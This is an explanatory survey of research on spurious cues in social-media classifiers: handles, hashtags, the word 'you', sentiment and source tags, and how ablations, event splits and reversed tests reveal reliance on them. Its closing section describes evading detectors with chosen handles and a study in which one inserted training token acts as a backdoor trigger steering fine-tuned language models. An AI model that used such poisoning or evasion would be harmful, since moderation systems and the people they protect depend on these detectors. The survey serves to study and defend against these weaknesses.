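Many developers now give a large language model written instructions for judging posts, without fine-tuning it on labelled examples. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added or swapped handles in the posts such a model moderates, but three studies changed related parts of the input.

A handle can indicate who is speaking, and stated sources affect how language models assess text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models assess 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models largely agreed when they saw only the text, but their agreement broke down when the prompt attributed the same statements to another language model or to a person of a given nationality. Those attributions were explicit, whereas a model has to infer the source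 from "RT @johanson".

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes a swap test of commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, that replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones and compared the hate-speech scores. Most terms for marginalised groups raised the score, though the effect was small for some groups. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. The differences were mostly larger in harmless text than in hate speech.

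The closest study to a test of @-mentions concerns the word "you". In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 1.25 million CivilComments posts. Among posts that most crowd raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with at least four such words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% of these two groups, respectively.

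To test whether the word "you" was itself responsible, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" and had Haiku judge the originals and the edits together in shuffled order. Among harmless replies deep in a discussion, the share Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. The effect grew with the number of replacements, up to three per comment.

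They also checked whether clumsy editing caused the gap. Another Claude model paraphrased each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once in the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the first kind and 18.1% of the second, nearly the same gap as with the simple replacement. Some replacements may have changed the correct label, since "You're lecturing a fence post" is more confrontational than "They're lecturing a fence post". But the pattern was just as strong among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting.

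Deeper replies in a discussion contain more second-person words, so Haiku's results made discussions seem to grow more toxic with each level of reply, although the crowd's labels showed a slight decline in toxicity. Adding an instruction that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself strengthened this false trend. A handle at the start of a reply also addresses someone, so language models could plausibly over-flag mentions for the same reason, but only a test with handles could show whether they do.

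Such a test on a large language model would need a further control, because the model can give different answers to the same text. When Yue and Vance had Haiku judge a sample again in a later batch, 2.4% of its decisions changed without any edit. The flip rate after changing handles would have to be well above the rate for unchanged posts to count as evidence. Finding a handle that the model has never seen is also harder, since developers rarely publish their training text. A newly invented string is probably the safest choice.

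## What happens to the score when the model is retrained without the cue?

Researchers often delete a suspect token from every post in the dataset, train a new model and compare its score with the old one's. The comparison shows how well a model of this kind can do without the token, but not how much the old model relied on it, because the new model can learn to use other tokens that carry the same information. Suppose an author mentions @johanson in every tweet and always ends with "shocking stuff". The old model might use only the handle, while a new model trained without handles can use the closing phrase and label the same tweets just as well.

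Testing both models on both versions of the test posts would reveal the substitution. With invented accuracies, the results might be:

| | Test posts with handles | Test posts without handles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained with handles | 85% | 78% |
| Model trained without handles | 83% | 84% |

The original model's accuracy falls from 85% to 78% when the handles are deleted from the test posts, so it seems to depend on them. A model retrained without handles reaches 84% by using the rest of the text. A retraining ablation compares only the 85% with the 84%, which makes a heavily used cue look unimportant.

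Some of the 7 points may come from the disruption that any deletion causes, which doesn't affect the retrained model. In *Trawling for Trolling*, Hitkul, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) deleted about half of the tokens at random from test posts, and a BERT classifier's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 60.8%. Part of that fall came from lost content and part, presumably, from sentences unlike any in the training data. Retraining on equally damaged posts would have helped separate the two effects.

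### When the score falls

A fall in the score can mean that the deleted tokens helped predict the label and the rest of the post couldn't fully replace them. Those tokens may have been a legitimate part of the message, or a spurious cue that also works on the test data. The score may also have fallen because deletion damaged the surrounding sentences, and a small fall may be due to chance.

A drop in accuracy on held-out posts from the same source doesn't show that the cue was legitimate, because a spurious cue can also predict the labels of those posts. Suppose a handle appears in 100 of 1,000 test posts, and 90 of those 100 have label A. A model that predicts A whenever the handle appears gets 90 of them right. If a model retrained without the handle gets only 80 right, accuracy on the full test set falls by one percentage point.

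This calculation uses only proportions in the collected data, so the result is the same whether people who mention the account really write more posts of type A or the researchers' search terms missed most of the other posts that mention it. The held-out posts came from the same search, so they have the same bias. In the example, the change is small because a cue found in a tenth of the posts can't affect the other nine tenths, and such changes tend to be small for the same reason.

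In a study of machine-written tweets, a detector's score fell without a cue that the researchers considered unwarranted. For *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics, such as Brexit and abortion. They had four language models write tweets with the same topics and stances. They also fine-tuned each model on 800 or 2,000 other tweets to make its writing more like a person's. Then they trained a RoBERTa-based detector to tell the human tweets from the machine-written ones.

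The fine-tuned models wrote mentions and links that didn't match those in human tweets, which made their tweets easier to detect. Dawkins and colleagues assumed that anyone running an influence campaign could add suitable mentions and links in a separate step. They therefore deleted all mentions and links from both kinds of tweets, and for comparison trained the detector on the unaltered tweets too. The table gives its accuracy before and after the deletion, in percent:

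| Model that wrote the tweets | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on 800 tweets | Fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.1 → 99.0 | 89.4 → 85.7 | 88.8 → 83.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.4 → 99.2 | 86.9 → 83.7 | 84.1 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.9 → 99.7 | 81.7 → 78.2 | 80.4 → 74.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.4 → 99.9 | 80.3 → 72.3 | 79.2 → 71.6 |

Accuracy fell for all eight fine-tuned models, by 3.2 to 8.0 points. Guessing would give 50%, so the largest fall removed about a quarter of that model's advantage over guessing. Each figure comes from a single run, but the test sets contained roughly 900 to 2,700 tweets, and the falls are 2.4 to 6.9 times their standard errors. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

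Whether 80.3% or 72.3% is the fairer score for GPT-4o depends on what real campaigns do. If their operators add believable handles, 80.3% overstates how well the detector would work. If they post the model's text unchanged, deleting the mentions discards useful evidence. The experiment doesn't show which of these operators do, or how much of the drop was due to mentions and how much to links.

The same study dealt with hashtags in another way. Its human tweets on feminism all contained at least one of five hashtags, because earlier researchers had used those hashtags to find them. A detector could have recognised human tweets by the hashtags alone. Dawkins and colleagues therefore used a pair of human and machine-written tweets only if both contained at least one of the five. Balancing a cue like this leaves the text intact but stops the cue from predicting the label.

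### When the score stays level

If the score stays the same after the model is retrained without the cue, the old model may have ignored the cue, or the new model may rely on other features in its place. Gains on some posts may also cancel losses on others, or the test set may be too small to reveal a change.

Tweets from models without fine-tuning show that a cue can be strongly tied to the label and still be easy for a detector to replace. Dawkins and colleagues compared the number of mentions and links in human tweets and in GPT-4o's on a scale from −1 to 1, where −1 would mean that every machine-written tweet had fewer than every human one. Before fine-tuning, the figure was −0.47 for mentions and −0.38 for links. GPT-4o hardly ever wrote either, so the presence of either was a good sign of a human author, but deleting them didn't lower the detector's accuracy.

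The detector had plenty of other evidence. On the same scale, GPT-4o's tweets scored 0.92 for emojis and 0.60 for length. Fine-tuning reduced these differences to 0.05 and 0.08, and the differences in mentions and links to 0.11 and −0.07. The number of mentions and links was now only weakly related to the label, but deleting them lowered the score by 8 points, perhaps because the handles and links themselves looked wrong. How much the score drops when a cue is removed therefore depends heavily on what else the model can use.

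Dawkins and colleagues made the same comparison for tweets that the four models wrote by paraphrasing or imitating human ones. Across all 20 sets of tweets from models without fine-tuning, changes in accuracy ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points and averaged about +0.1. This range roughly shows how much the score varies when deletion has little effect. All eight falls for the fine-tuned models were larger than 2.5 points.

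*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) describes a more extreme case of substitution in a popular collection of about 21,000 real and 23,000 fake news articles. The real articles all came from the news agency Reuters, whose name appeared in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones. These are full articles, not social-media posts, but the agency's name works much like a handle that appears with only one label.

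Verma trained a logistic regression on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Before any cleaning, it reached an F1 of 0.9935. Deleting the opening line that names the city and agency, along with every other mention of the agency, lowered F1 by only 0.0049. Removing duplicate articles alone lowered it by 0.0070, and doing both lowered it by 0.0121, to 0.9814.

The classifier did not need the agency's name because the two kinds of articles also differ in many other words. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays are typical of the agency's reports, whereas "video", "featured image" and "getty images" are typical of the websites that published the fake articles. The classifier still reached an F1 of 0.926 after the 1,000 single words with the largest weights were deleted from the vocabulary. Headlines alone gave almost the same score, so even a text about as short as a tweet can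 contain enough other cues.

A stronger model can make better use of the cues that remain after cleaning. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the cleaned articles and got an F1 of 0.9993, higher than the logistic regression had scored with the agency's name still in the text. So a high score after cleaning doesn't prove that the model has stopped recognising the source.

The falls in F1 are small partly because the scores were already close to the maximum. The gap between F1 and a perfect score nearly tripled, from 0.0065 to 0.0186. Before the duplicates were removed, 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training data. Removing the duplicates changed both the training and test sets, and part of the fall must come from losing those easy test articles.

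The score may also stay level because the model never relied on the cue, as may be the case with Ravuru and Srivastava's sentiment classifiers. Their editing test detected no reliance on the predictive words they had found, and debiasing the models against those words didn't help. Retraining alone couldn't have distinguished this case from the fake-news one.

One can estimate in advance how easily a model could find substitutes for hashtags. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) describes a way to do this for tweets that are for or against something. The method uses hashtags that occur at least five times in the training data and appear with one stance more than 60% of the time. Each test tweet is then labeled with the stance that its original hashtag suggests. If these labels usually match the stance in the rest of the tweet, the hashtag was largely redundant, and a model trained without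 it should do about as well.

### When the score rises

A model may score higher without a cue because the cue caused errors. A handle that occurs in only two training tweets, both labelled A by chance, can bias the prediction for a later tweet towards A. Deleting handles prevents such errors and leaves the model with fewer rare tokens to fit. The higher score may also be due to chance or a change in the test set. The gender classifier's gain of less than one point could have come from any of these.

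Deleting the cue can even raise the score, because it makes some tweets identical. If one copy is in the training set and another in the test set, the model has already seen the test tweet and its label. After replacing links with a placeholder in a hate-speech corpus, Ramponi and Tonelli removed 10,911 duplicates, including tweets with more than 100 copies. To avoid this, one can remove duplicates after altering the text but before splitting the data, and then use the same posts for both models.

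Whether the score rises or falls can also depend on the type of model. Misra, Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *NLDS-UCSC at SemEval-2016 Task 6*, built classifiers for stance on five topics. Instead of labelling training tweets by hand, they searched for hashtags such as #ProChoice and #ProLife and let the hashtag determine the label. Because they suspected that these hashtags were hiding the value of other features, they deleted all hashtags from the training and test tweets and retrained. The table shows the average F1 for the "favor" and "against" labels before and after:

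| Topic | Model using single words | Model using grammatically linked words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abortion | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Atheism | 0.64 → 0.63 | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| Climate change | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.36 → 0.38 |
| Feminism | 0.49 → 0.47 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.57 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.54 |

The single-word model got worse on four topics and the linked-word model got better on four, while the other scores did not change. Misra and colleagues report that the useful single words were mainly hashtags, so the single-word model lost much of its best evidence. The linked-word model may have improved because it had to learn from the sentences. Most of the changes are 0.01 to 0.03 and have no error estimates, so their consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single change.

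Hashtags are a borderline case, because one like #ProLife expresses an opinion and is legitimate evidence of stance. *Stance Detection on Tweets* (2018) tested adding cues rather than removing them, starting with a classifier that used single words from Turkish tweets. Adding hashtags improved the results, but adding features based on links and emoticons made the results slightly worse. The link and emoticon features therefore either carried no extra information about stance or added more noise than information.

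### A hate-speech experiment that left the mentions in

In their work on hate speech, Ramponi and Tonelli fine-tuned BERT separately on posts from Twitter, Reddit, Gab and the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. In the Twitter data, "rt" and the placeholder "[user]" were among the tokens most associated with hate, and BERT wrongly flagged the harmless post "RT [user]: I'm mad at this". The work is not a test of mentions, though it is easy to mistake for one.

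However, they chose tokens for removal by averaging each token's score over the four platforms. This favoured words associated with hate on all four and lowered the rank of tokens specific to one, such as "rt". Two annotators then sorted the top 200 tokens. The experiments used the tokens that both considered spurious: 40 related to identity, such as "muslim" and "women", and 82 others.

Neither "rt" nor "[user]" is on either list. The 82 tokens unrelated to identity include "people", "country", "streets" and "mad", along with many word endings such as "##s" and "##ing". If a retrained model had stopped flagging the example tweet, the reason could have been "mad" rather than the retweet marker or the mention.

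Ramponi and Tonelli either removed the listed tokens from the training posts or replaced each with the same special mask token. They left the test posts unchanged, so the tokens still appeared there. The table gives averages over three runs per model, in percent. The false positive rate is calculated only on test posts that contain an identity term.

| Change to the training posts | F1, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positive rate, same platform | False positive rate, other platforms |
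| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.57 | 63.98 | 17.35 | 23.62 |
| Other tokens removed | 72.67 | 63.90 | 17.99 | 25.63 |
| Other tokens masked | 72.83 | 63.90 | 16.53 | 23.16 |
| Identity terms removed | 72.00 | 62.61 | 13.34 | 17.20 |
| Identity terms masked | 72.31 | 62.03 | 9.11 | 11.80 |

Removing or masking the 82 other tokens lowered F1 by less than a point on the same platform and hardly changed it on other platforms. For the Twitter model, removal lowered F1 on tweets from 68.8 to 67.9, but the standard deviation across runs was as high as 1.0. These scores don't show that the tokens did much harm, nor do they show what removing "rt" or "[user]" would have done.

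Masking the identity terms had a much clearer effect, roughly halving the false positive rate. It also lowered F1 by 1.3 points on the same platform and 2.0 on others. The researchers define hate speech as targeting people for belonging to a protected group, so the names of groups carry some information about the label, and losing it may partly explain the fall in F1. A developer could still prefer the masked model despite its lower F1, because it wrongly flags far fewer harmless posts about minorities.

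Removal and masking probably give different results because they leave the model with different substitutes for the cue. Suppose a post labeled hateful reads "muslims are ruining this country". If the researchers delete "muslims", the post keeps its hateful label, and the model has to link that label to "ruining" or another remaining word. If they replace "muslims" with the mask token, the model can link the label to the mask, which does no harm on the test posts because the mask never appears in them. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest this explanation but didn't test it directly.

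Masking identity terms lowered the false positive rate more than removing them did, both on the same platform and on others. For the 82 other tokens, removal slightly raised the rate and masking slightly lowered it, but these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

### Comparing the changes

The table below compares these results with Basile and colleagues' test of a gender classifier. Scores are in percent. The figures for Dawkins and colleagues and for Misra and colleagues are averages over all the relevant sets of tweets or topics.

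| Study | Tokens deleted | Measure | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basile and colleagues | Handles | Accuracy | 81.6 | 81.4 | −0.2 |
| Dawkins and colleagues, fine-tuned writers | Mentions and links | Accuracy | 83.85 | 78.71 | −5.14 |
| Dawkins and colleagues, other writers | Mentions and links | Accuracy | 93.96 | 94.10 | +0.14 |
| Misra and colleagues, single words | Hashtags | F1 | 54.8 | 52.4 | −2.4 |
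| Misra and colleagues, linked words | Hashtags | F1 | 50.6 | 52.2 | +1.6 |
| Ramponi and Tonelli, same platform | 82 tokens unrelated to identity, in training only | F1 | 73.57 | 72.67 | −0.90 |
| Verma | Source tag | F1 | 99.35 | 98.86 | −0.49 |
| Verma | Source tag, plus duplicate articles | F1 | 99.35 | 98.14 | −1.21 |

The cues can't be ranked by these changes because the tasks, measures and starting scores differ. In several rows the change is about a point or less, which may be within the score's normal variation.

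*Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026) describes a way to measure such small changes, using legal opinions. The method deletes one word at a time, retrains the classifier and records the change in F1, for 18,575 candidate words in one task and 18,557 in another. Every version uses the same three-way split of the opinions, with each part serving once as the test data, so no word's result can come from a different selection of documents.

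To measure how much the results vary by chance, the researchers repeated more than 1,100 of the deletions in each task with a second split of the opinions. If deleting a word raises F1 by 0.002 with one split and lowers it by 0.001 with the other, there is no good reason to delete it. They used this variation to set a "noise floor" and disregarded any word whose benefit was below it.

The same design would work for handles, links and retweet markers. Where the author's identity could be a cue, no author should appear in both the training and test sets. Testing every token this way is practical only for classifiers that train quickly. The first of the two legal tasks needed more than 55,000 training runs. At 10 minutes each, the fastest time that Ramponi and Tonelli report for BERT, that many runs would take over a year on one graphics card. A study using BERT would have to choose a few suspect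 tokens first and repeat each comparison with several data splits and random seeds.

Many developers delete mentions without aiming to compare scores with and without them. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) removes mentions and links from training and test tweets on the grounds that they add no meaningful content. *Comparative sentiment analysis of public perception* (2025) removes mentions to reduce noise, and also removes hashtags. That may be reasonable for sentiment, but the detector of machine-written tweets lost up to 8 points from a similar step. To find out whether deletion raises or lowers the score on a new task, a developer has to train on the unaltered posts too.

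## How much accuracy is lost when the cue stops matching the label?

A shortcut may cost nothing on an ordinary held-out test, where the cue matches the label as often as in training. Suppose the cue suggests the right label in a share q of the posts. If the classifier's accuracy is A on those posts and D on the posts where the cue suggests the wrong label, then

overall accuracy = q × A + (1 − q) × D.

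The table compares two invented classifiers. One follows the cue and correctly labels 95% of posts where the cue matches the label (A) but only 25% of posts where it doesn't (D). The other ignores the cue and correctly labels 80% of both kinds of posts.

| Test set | q | Follows the cue | Ignores the cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary held-out posts | 90% | 88% | 80% |
| Cue unrelated to the label | 50% | 60% | 80% |
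| Cue reversed | 10% | 32% | 80% |

The wrong classifier scores highest on the ordinary test. Following the cue improves accuracy as long as the cue matches the label in more than about 79% of posts, so whether it does harm depends on how often the two match in the posts the classifier labels after deployment.

Researchers change q in two ways. The first is to split the data by event, author or time, so that a handle tied to one event or person mostly disappears from the test posts. This uses posts much as they occur and resembles deployment on new material, but it changes many things besides the cue. The second is to build a test set in which the cue is still present but is unrelated to the label or points to the wrong one. This comes closer to isolating the cue, but the test set may represent a situation that never arises.

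### Rumours about unseen events

*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) splits three collections of tweets by event. The collectors of two of them, Twitter15 and Twitter16, searched for keywords from fact-checked claims and gave every tweet about an event the same label. Annotators labelled each post separately in the third, PHEME. All three collections use four labels (not a rumour, true, false and unverified) in roughly equal numbers, so random guessing would be about 25% accurate.

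The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labelled true, and 78 of them contain "paul walker". With Wu and Hooi's proportions, a random split would put about 54 of these posts in the training set and 18 in the test set. A model could classify those 18 correctly by learning the name. Some tweets had identical copies in both sets.

Wu and Hooi tested eight detectors, including BERT and RoBERTa, 20 times each. The table gives the range of their average accuracies.

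| Collection | Posts | Events | Same events in training and test | Test events unseen in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | 298 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 818 | 182 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 973 | 9 | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

The best accuracy on Twitter16 thus fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. BERT scored between 38% and 41% on unseen events in all three collections.

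These drops don't measure the effect of any single cue. Posts about an event share its keywords, often whole sentences, and presumably hashtags, links and the handles of the people involved. Testing on events that are absent from the training data removes all of these shared cues at once. It also introduces new subject matter, which could be harder even for a model that doesn't rely on shortcuts.

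The split leaves other cues in place. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine tweets from several earlier collections, some of which supplied tweets with only one label. Wu and Hooi trained a simple classifier using only the number of interactions each post received and the length of time they spanned. It reached 55.6% on unseen events in Twitter16, 11 points more than the best detector. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it scored 26.9%, about the same as guessing.

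Author identity may be another remaining cue. Most accounts in Twitter15 posted tweets with only one label. When Wu and Hooi added a summary of each account's posts to a simple text classifier, it beat the best earlier detector on unseen events by 19.0 points on Twitter15, 20.6 on Twitter16 and 2.9 on PHEME. They attribute the gain to writing style and credibility that carry over from one event to the next. But they split the data by event, not by author, so the gain may partly come from recognising accounts that had only one label in the training data, as can happen with the few prolific authors in the hate-speech data.

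The problem with new events persists in *LLM-based Few-Shot Early Rumor Detection with Imitation Agent* (2025), which reports that detectors trained on pre-pandemic tweets generally did worse on COVID-19 rumours than detectors trained on such rumours.

Each split removes different cues, so it makes sense to use several. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) describes four: holding out three of PHEME's nine events, training on Twitter and testing on Reddit, training on one collection and testing on another, and testing on the latest 300 posts. The last is especially relevant to handles because their links to a label tend to be unstable.

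### Bot detectors with a reversed cue

Social bots are software-run accounts that imitate people. In *Bot Meets Shortcut*, Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2025) built reversed tests for classifiers that detect these bots. The cues were the sentiment, emotion, topic and values expressed in an account's tweets, not its mentions.

To make sentiment a cue, they ran an existing sentiment classifier over the tweets and sorted the accounts by tone. The training set then contained, for instance, only positive bots and negative humans. The reversed test set contained only negative bots and positive humans, and in a third set, tone and label were unrelated. For comparison, they also trained on a balanced set of about the same size. The table shows accuracy on Twibot-20, a standard collection of Twitter accounts, first after balanced training and then after training with the cue, in percent:

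| Cue | Test with the cue reversed | Test with the cue unrelated to the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | 68.2 → 5.1 | 68.5 → 52.3 |
| Emotion | 68.4 → 11.0 | 68.7 → 52.0 |
| Topic | 66.3 → 16.4 | 68.4 → 53.5 |
| Values | 69.1 → 18.0 | 67.9 → 55.0 |

With balanced training, accuracy was about the same on both test sets, so the accounts in the reversed set weren't inherently harder to classify.

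The model labelled nearly every account by its sentiment, even in the set where sentiment was unrelated to the label and its 52.3% accuracy was close to what guessing would give. That set has 2,004 accounts, exactly twice as many as the reversed set. If sentiment suggests the wrong label for half of them, and the model gets 5.1% of that half right, as it did in the reversed test, it must get 99.5% of the other half right.

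The model's confidence scores also did not signal its errors. On a reversed test set of 1,002 accounts, the same size as the sentiment set, the model was more than 90% confident about 946 accounts. After balanced training, that number fell to 510.

These figures show a worst case. Zheng and colleagues imposed the correlation by selecting accounts, and it had no exceptions, so following the tone never caused an error in training. Relying on a handle with 90 of its 100 posts in one class would cause ten errors. Every account also had a tone, whereas a particular handle appears in only some posts. In one of the other collections they used, bots and humans tweeted about similar topics. Zheng and colleagues also trained only a small classifier on the output of an unchanged RoBERTa, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

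The loss of accuracy also varied by dataset. On Cresci-2015, an older set of accounts, making topic a cue lowered accuracy in the reversed test only from 98.5% to 94.1%, probably because the bots there are easy to recognise by other means, which leaves few errors for a cue to correct during training. More data about each account didn't necessarily help. On Twibot-20, the accuracy of a detector that also used the connections between accounts fell from 71.0% to 6.0% when the sentiment cue was reversed.

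Zheng and colleagues then tried to weaken the cue by having a DeepSeek language model rewrite training tweets with a different sentiment and as few other changes as possible. They used the rewritten tweets in three ways:

| Use of the rewritten tweets | Sentiment reversed | Sentiment unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.1% | 52.3% |
| Mix original and rewritten tweets to balance each account | 22.9% | 55.9% |
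| Give half of the accounts in each class rewritten tweets | 28.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tune RoBERTa on pairs of original and rewritten tweets | 41.5% | 58.0% |

Even the best accuracy in the reversed test is still worse than guessing and 27 points below the accuracy with balanced training. Rewriting also helped in most other cases, but fine-tuning on the pairs lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 61.5% on Cresci-2015 when values were the cue.

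Rewriting can also change handles. One example in the instructions to the language model turns a retweet about cinema tickets into one about groceries and replaces both of its handles with invented ones. This edit changes two possible cues, the topic and the handles, so a gain from such edits might not be due to the topic alone.

### Misinformation detectors

In *Truth over Tricks* (2025), Wan, Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on 16 collections of rumours, fake news and other false claims. They first selected existing texts so that a cue such as sentiment predicted the label in training but not in the test. The results were mixed. With sentiment as the cue, the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on PHEME and from 96.1% to 90.2% on tweets about vaccines, but rose from 47.6% to 57.1% on a collection of celebrity gossip. Some of these test sets were apparently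 tiny, since the gossip percentages match 10 and 12 correct answers out of 21.

For a stronger test, Llama 3 rewrote the texts to insert a cue, whose relation to the label again changed between training and test. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the 16 collections. The two models on the right were given instructions but were not trained on these texts.

| Inserted cue | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral, instructed | Llama 3, instructed |
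| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.1 | 80.2 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 19.2 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8 | 6.7 | 54.3 | 56.4 |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0 | 6.4 | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| Style of a male or female author | 74.3 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

BERT and DeBERTa lost most of their accuracy when the first three cues stopped matching the label. After training on texts with inserted sentiment, DeBERTa also became better at classifying sentiment in unrelated data, a task it was not trained for.

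The small drop for the author's gender doesn't show that the detectors resist such a cue. Three experts who read the rewritten texts could hardly tell which age or gender Llama 3 had tried to imitate, so the texts probably contained little of the cue for a model to learn.

The instructed models, which Wan and colleagues describe as robust, had no chance to learn the correlation between cue and label because they never saw the training data that contained it. On these figures, a small instructed language model avoids the shortcut but starts from much lower accuracy, though larger current models may start higher.

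Rewriting helped here too, this time applied to both training and test texts. Paraphrasing raised BERT's accuracy from 8.8% to 58.6% when the cue was tone, but only from 9.1% to 14.7% when it was sentiment, because a paraphrase tends to keep the sentiment. Summaries that left out irrelevant features raised accuracy with the sentiment cue to 40.0%. When the inserted cue had done little harm, as with gender, rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy by about three to four points.

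### Are larger or generative models less prone?

The cue most like a handle in these experiments is the word "honestly", which Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, inserted into reviews from the site Yelp. In the training data, it appeared in every five-star review, in no one-star review, and in 25%, 50% and 75% of those in between. The reversed test set put it in every one-star review and no five-star review. They did the same with texts labelled with one of four emotions. The table gives macro-F1 with the cue as in training and then reversed, in percent:

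| Fine-tuned model | Star ratings | Emotions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 62.5 → 31.4 | 83.4 → 35.3 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 51.4 → 47.2 | 76.1 → 44.2 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 72.3 → 16.1 | 67.5 → 56.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 55.5 → 45.6 | 71.4 → 48.5 |

All the models depended less on the cues when the correlation in training was weaker. The Llama models are far larger than BERT and usually lost less accuracy, but the largest model had the biggest drop on star ratings and the smallest on emotions. Neither of its drops was statistically significant, presumably because its results varied a lot between runs. Size is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose. Even similar models can differ, as BERT and RoBERTa did in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests.

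Newer models still learn such cues. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct. Each solution ended with one of three opinions about its correctness. In the training data, one of these opinions appeared in 95% of the solutions with one label and 5% of those with the other. These percentages were reversed in the test data.

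AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen correct solution a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the reversed test, the fine-tuned models had an average AUROC of 0.06 to 0.08, so they nearly always scored the incorrect solution higher. The same models without fine-tuning reached only 0.11, because they already tended to agree with a stated opinion. Skipping fine-tuning therefore doesn't protect a model from a cue it already relies on.

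Matton and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining. They ran the model on copies of each text with every possible value of the cue and averaged the predictions, which raised the fine-tuned models' AUROC to about 0.7. The method works because, if the cue and the content are independent given the label, a cue s shifts the model's log-odds by the same amount in every text:

λ(s) = log [P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)].

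If every post gets the same set of handles, the same shifts apply to every post and no longer affect their ranking. The probabilities can still be too high or too low. The method also requires knowing the cue and its possible values, and there may be thousands of handles.

Another proposed protection is a generative classifier. BERT is discriminative, so it estimates the probability of each label given the text. A generative classifier estimates the probability of the whole text given each label, and picks the label that makes the text most probable. Some researchers, working mainly with images, have argued that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

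Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for text in *Generative vs Discriminative?*. They had a language model rewrite positive film reviews mostly in Gen Z slang and negative ones mostly in Shakespearean English. When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training reviews, BERT and a generative GPT-2 were both about 90% accurate overall. But in the group with the lowest accuracy, BERT got about 27% right and GPT-2 almost none.

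BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than the way they classify, so Kasa and colleagues also compared a small generative network with a discriminative one of nearly equal size, using artificial data. The generative network again did worse. They argue that a generative classifier has to model everything in the input, including the cue, whereas a discriminative one can ignore input that doesn't help it predict the label. By the same reasoning, a generative classifier would have to model every handle in a tweet, though they didn't test handles.

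The best result on real comments came from a hybrid model, which trains on text and label together but predicts only the label. On the CivilComments toxicity data, pretrained BERT reached 44.8% accuracy in its worst group and the generative GPT-2 reached 32.8%. A hybrid based on filling in masked words reached 50.0%, but one based on GPT-2 reached only 40.6%. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

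### What authors can exploit

Authors choose whom their posts mention, so they can mislead a detector that relies on mentions without changing the message. In the earlier calculation, a handle nine times as common in one class outweighed words that favoured the other by 4 to 1, so adding a handle typical of harmless posts could get an abusive post past the detector. An author could also leave out a handle associated with abuse and refer to the person by name. An author who could post variants and see which ones stayed up could learn which handles work without access to the model.

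This is an inference from how the shortcut works. None of the experiments above measured how often authors could evade a detector by using handles it had learned to link to a label. The handles added to the airline tweets were random and had no such link.

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *LoRA Users Beware* that a single token can control a classifier. They inserted one date into every training text of one class and fine-tuned language models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Then they inserted a date into each of the 25,000 test texts. A model trained with dates in class 0 assigned 24,686 of the texts to class 0, and one trained with dates in class 1 assigned 24,488 to class 1. Without the manipulation, the split was 14,003 to 10,997. They report the same pattern in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

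An attacker in that experiment has to tamper with the training data, which most people who post on a platform can't do. But biased data collection can accidentally make a handle correlate with a label, and anyone who discovers the correlation could then exploit it. Ordinary tests may not reveal the problem. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that, in one of the smaller models, accuracy on texts without the token stayed mostly flat while reliance on the token grew.

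A shortcut can also harm people who aren't trying to evade detection. If a detector associates an account with abuse, it may flag people who mention that account to defend its owner or report a threat. If a platform retrains its detector on recent posts, a group could in principle deliberately create that association by repeatedly mentioning its target in abusive posts.

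## Should mentions be deleted, replaced or kept?

Deleting all handles stops people from using them to manipulate the classifier, but a handle is sometimes the only evidence in a post for the correct label. Whether to delete handles therefore depends on the classification task.

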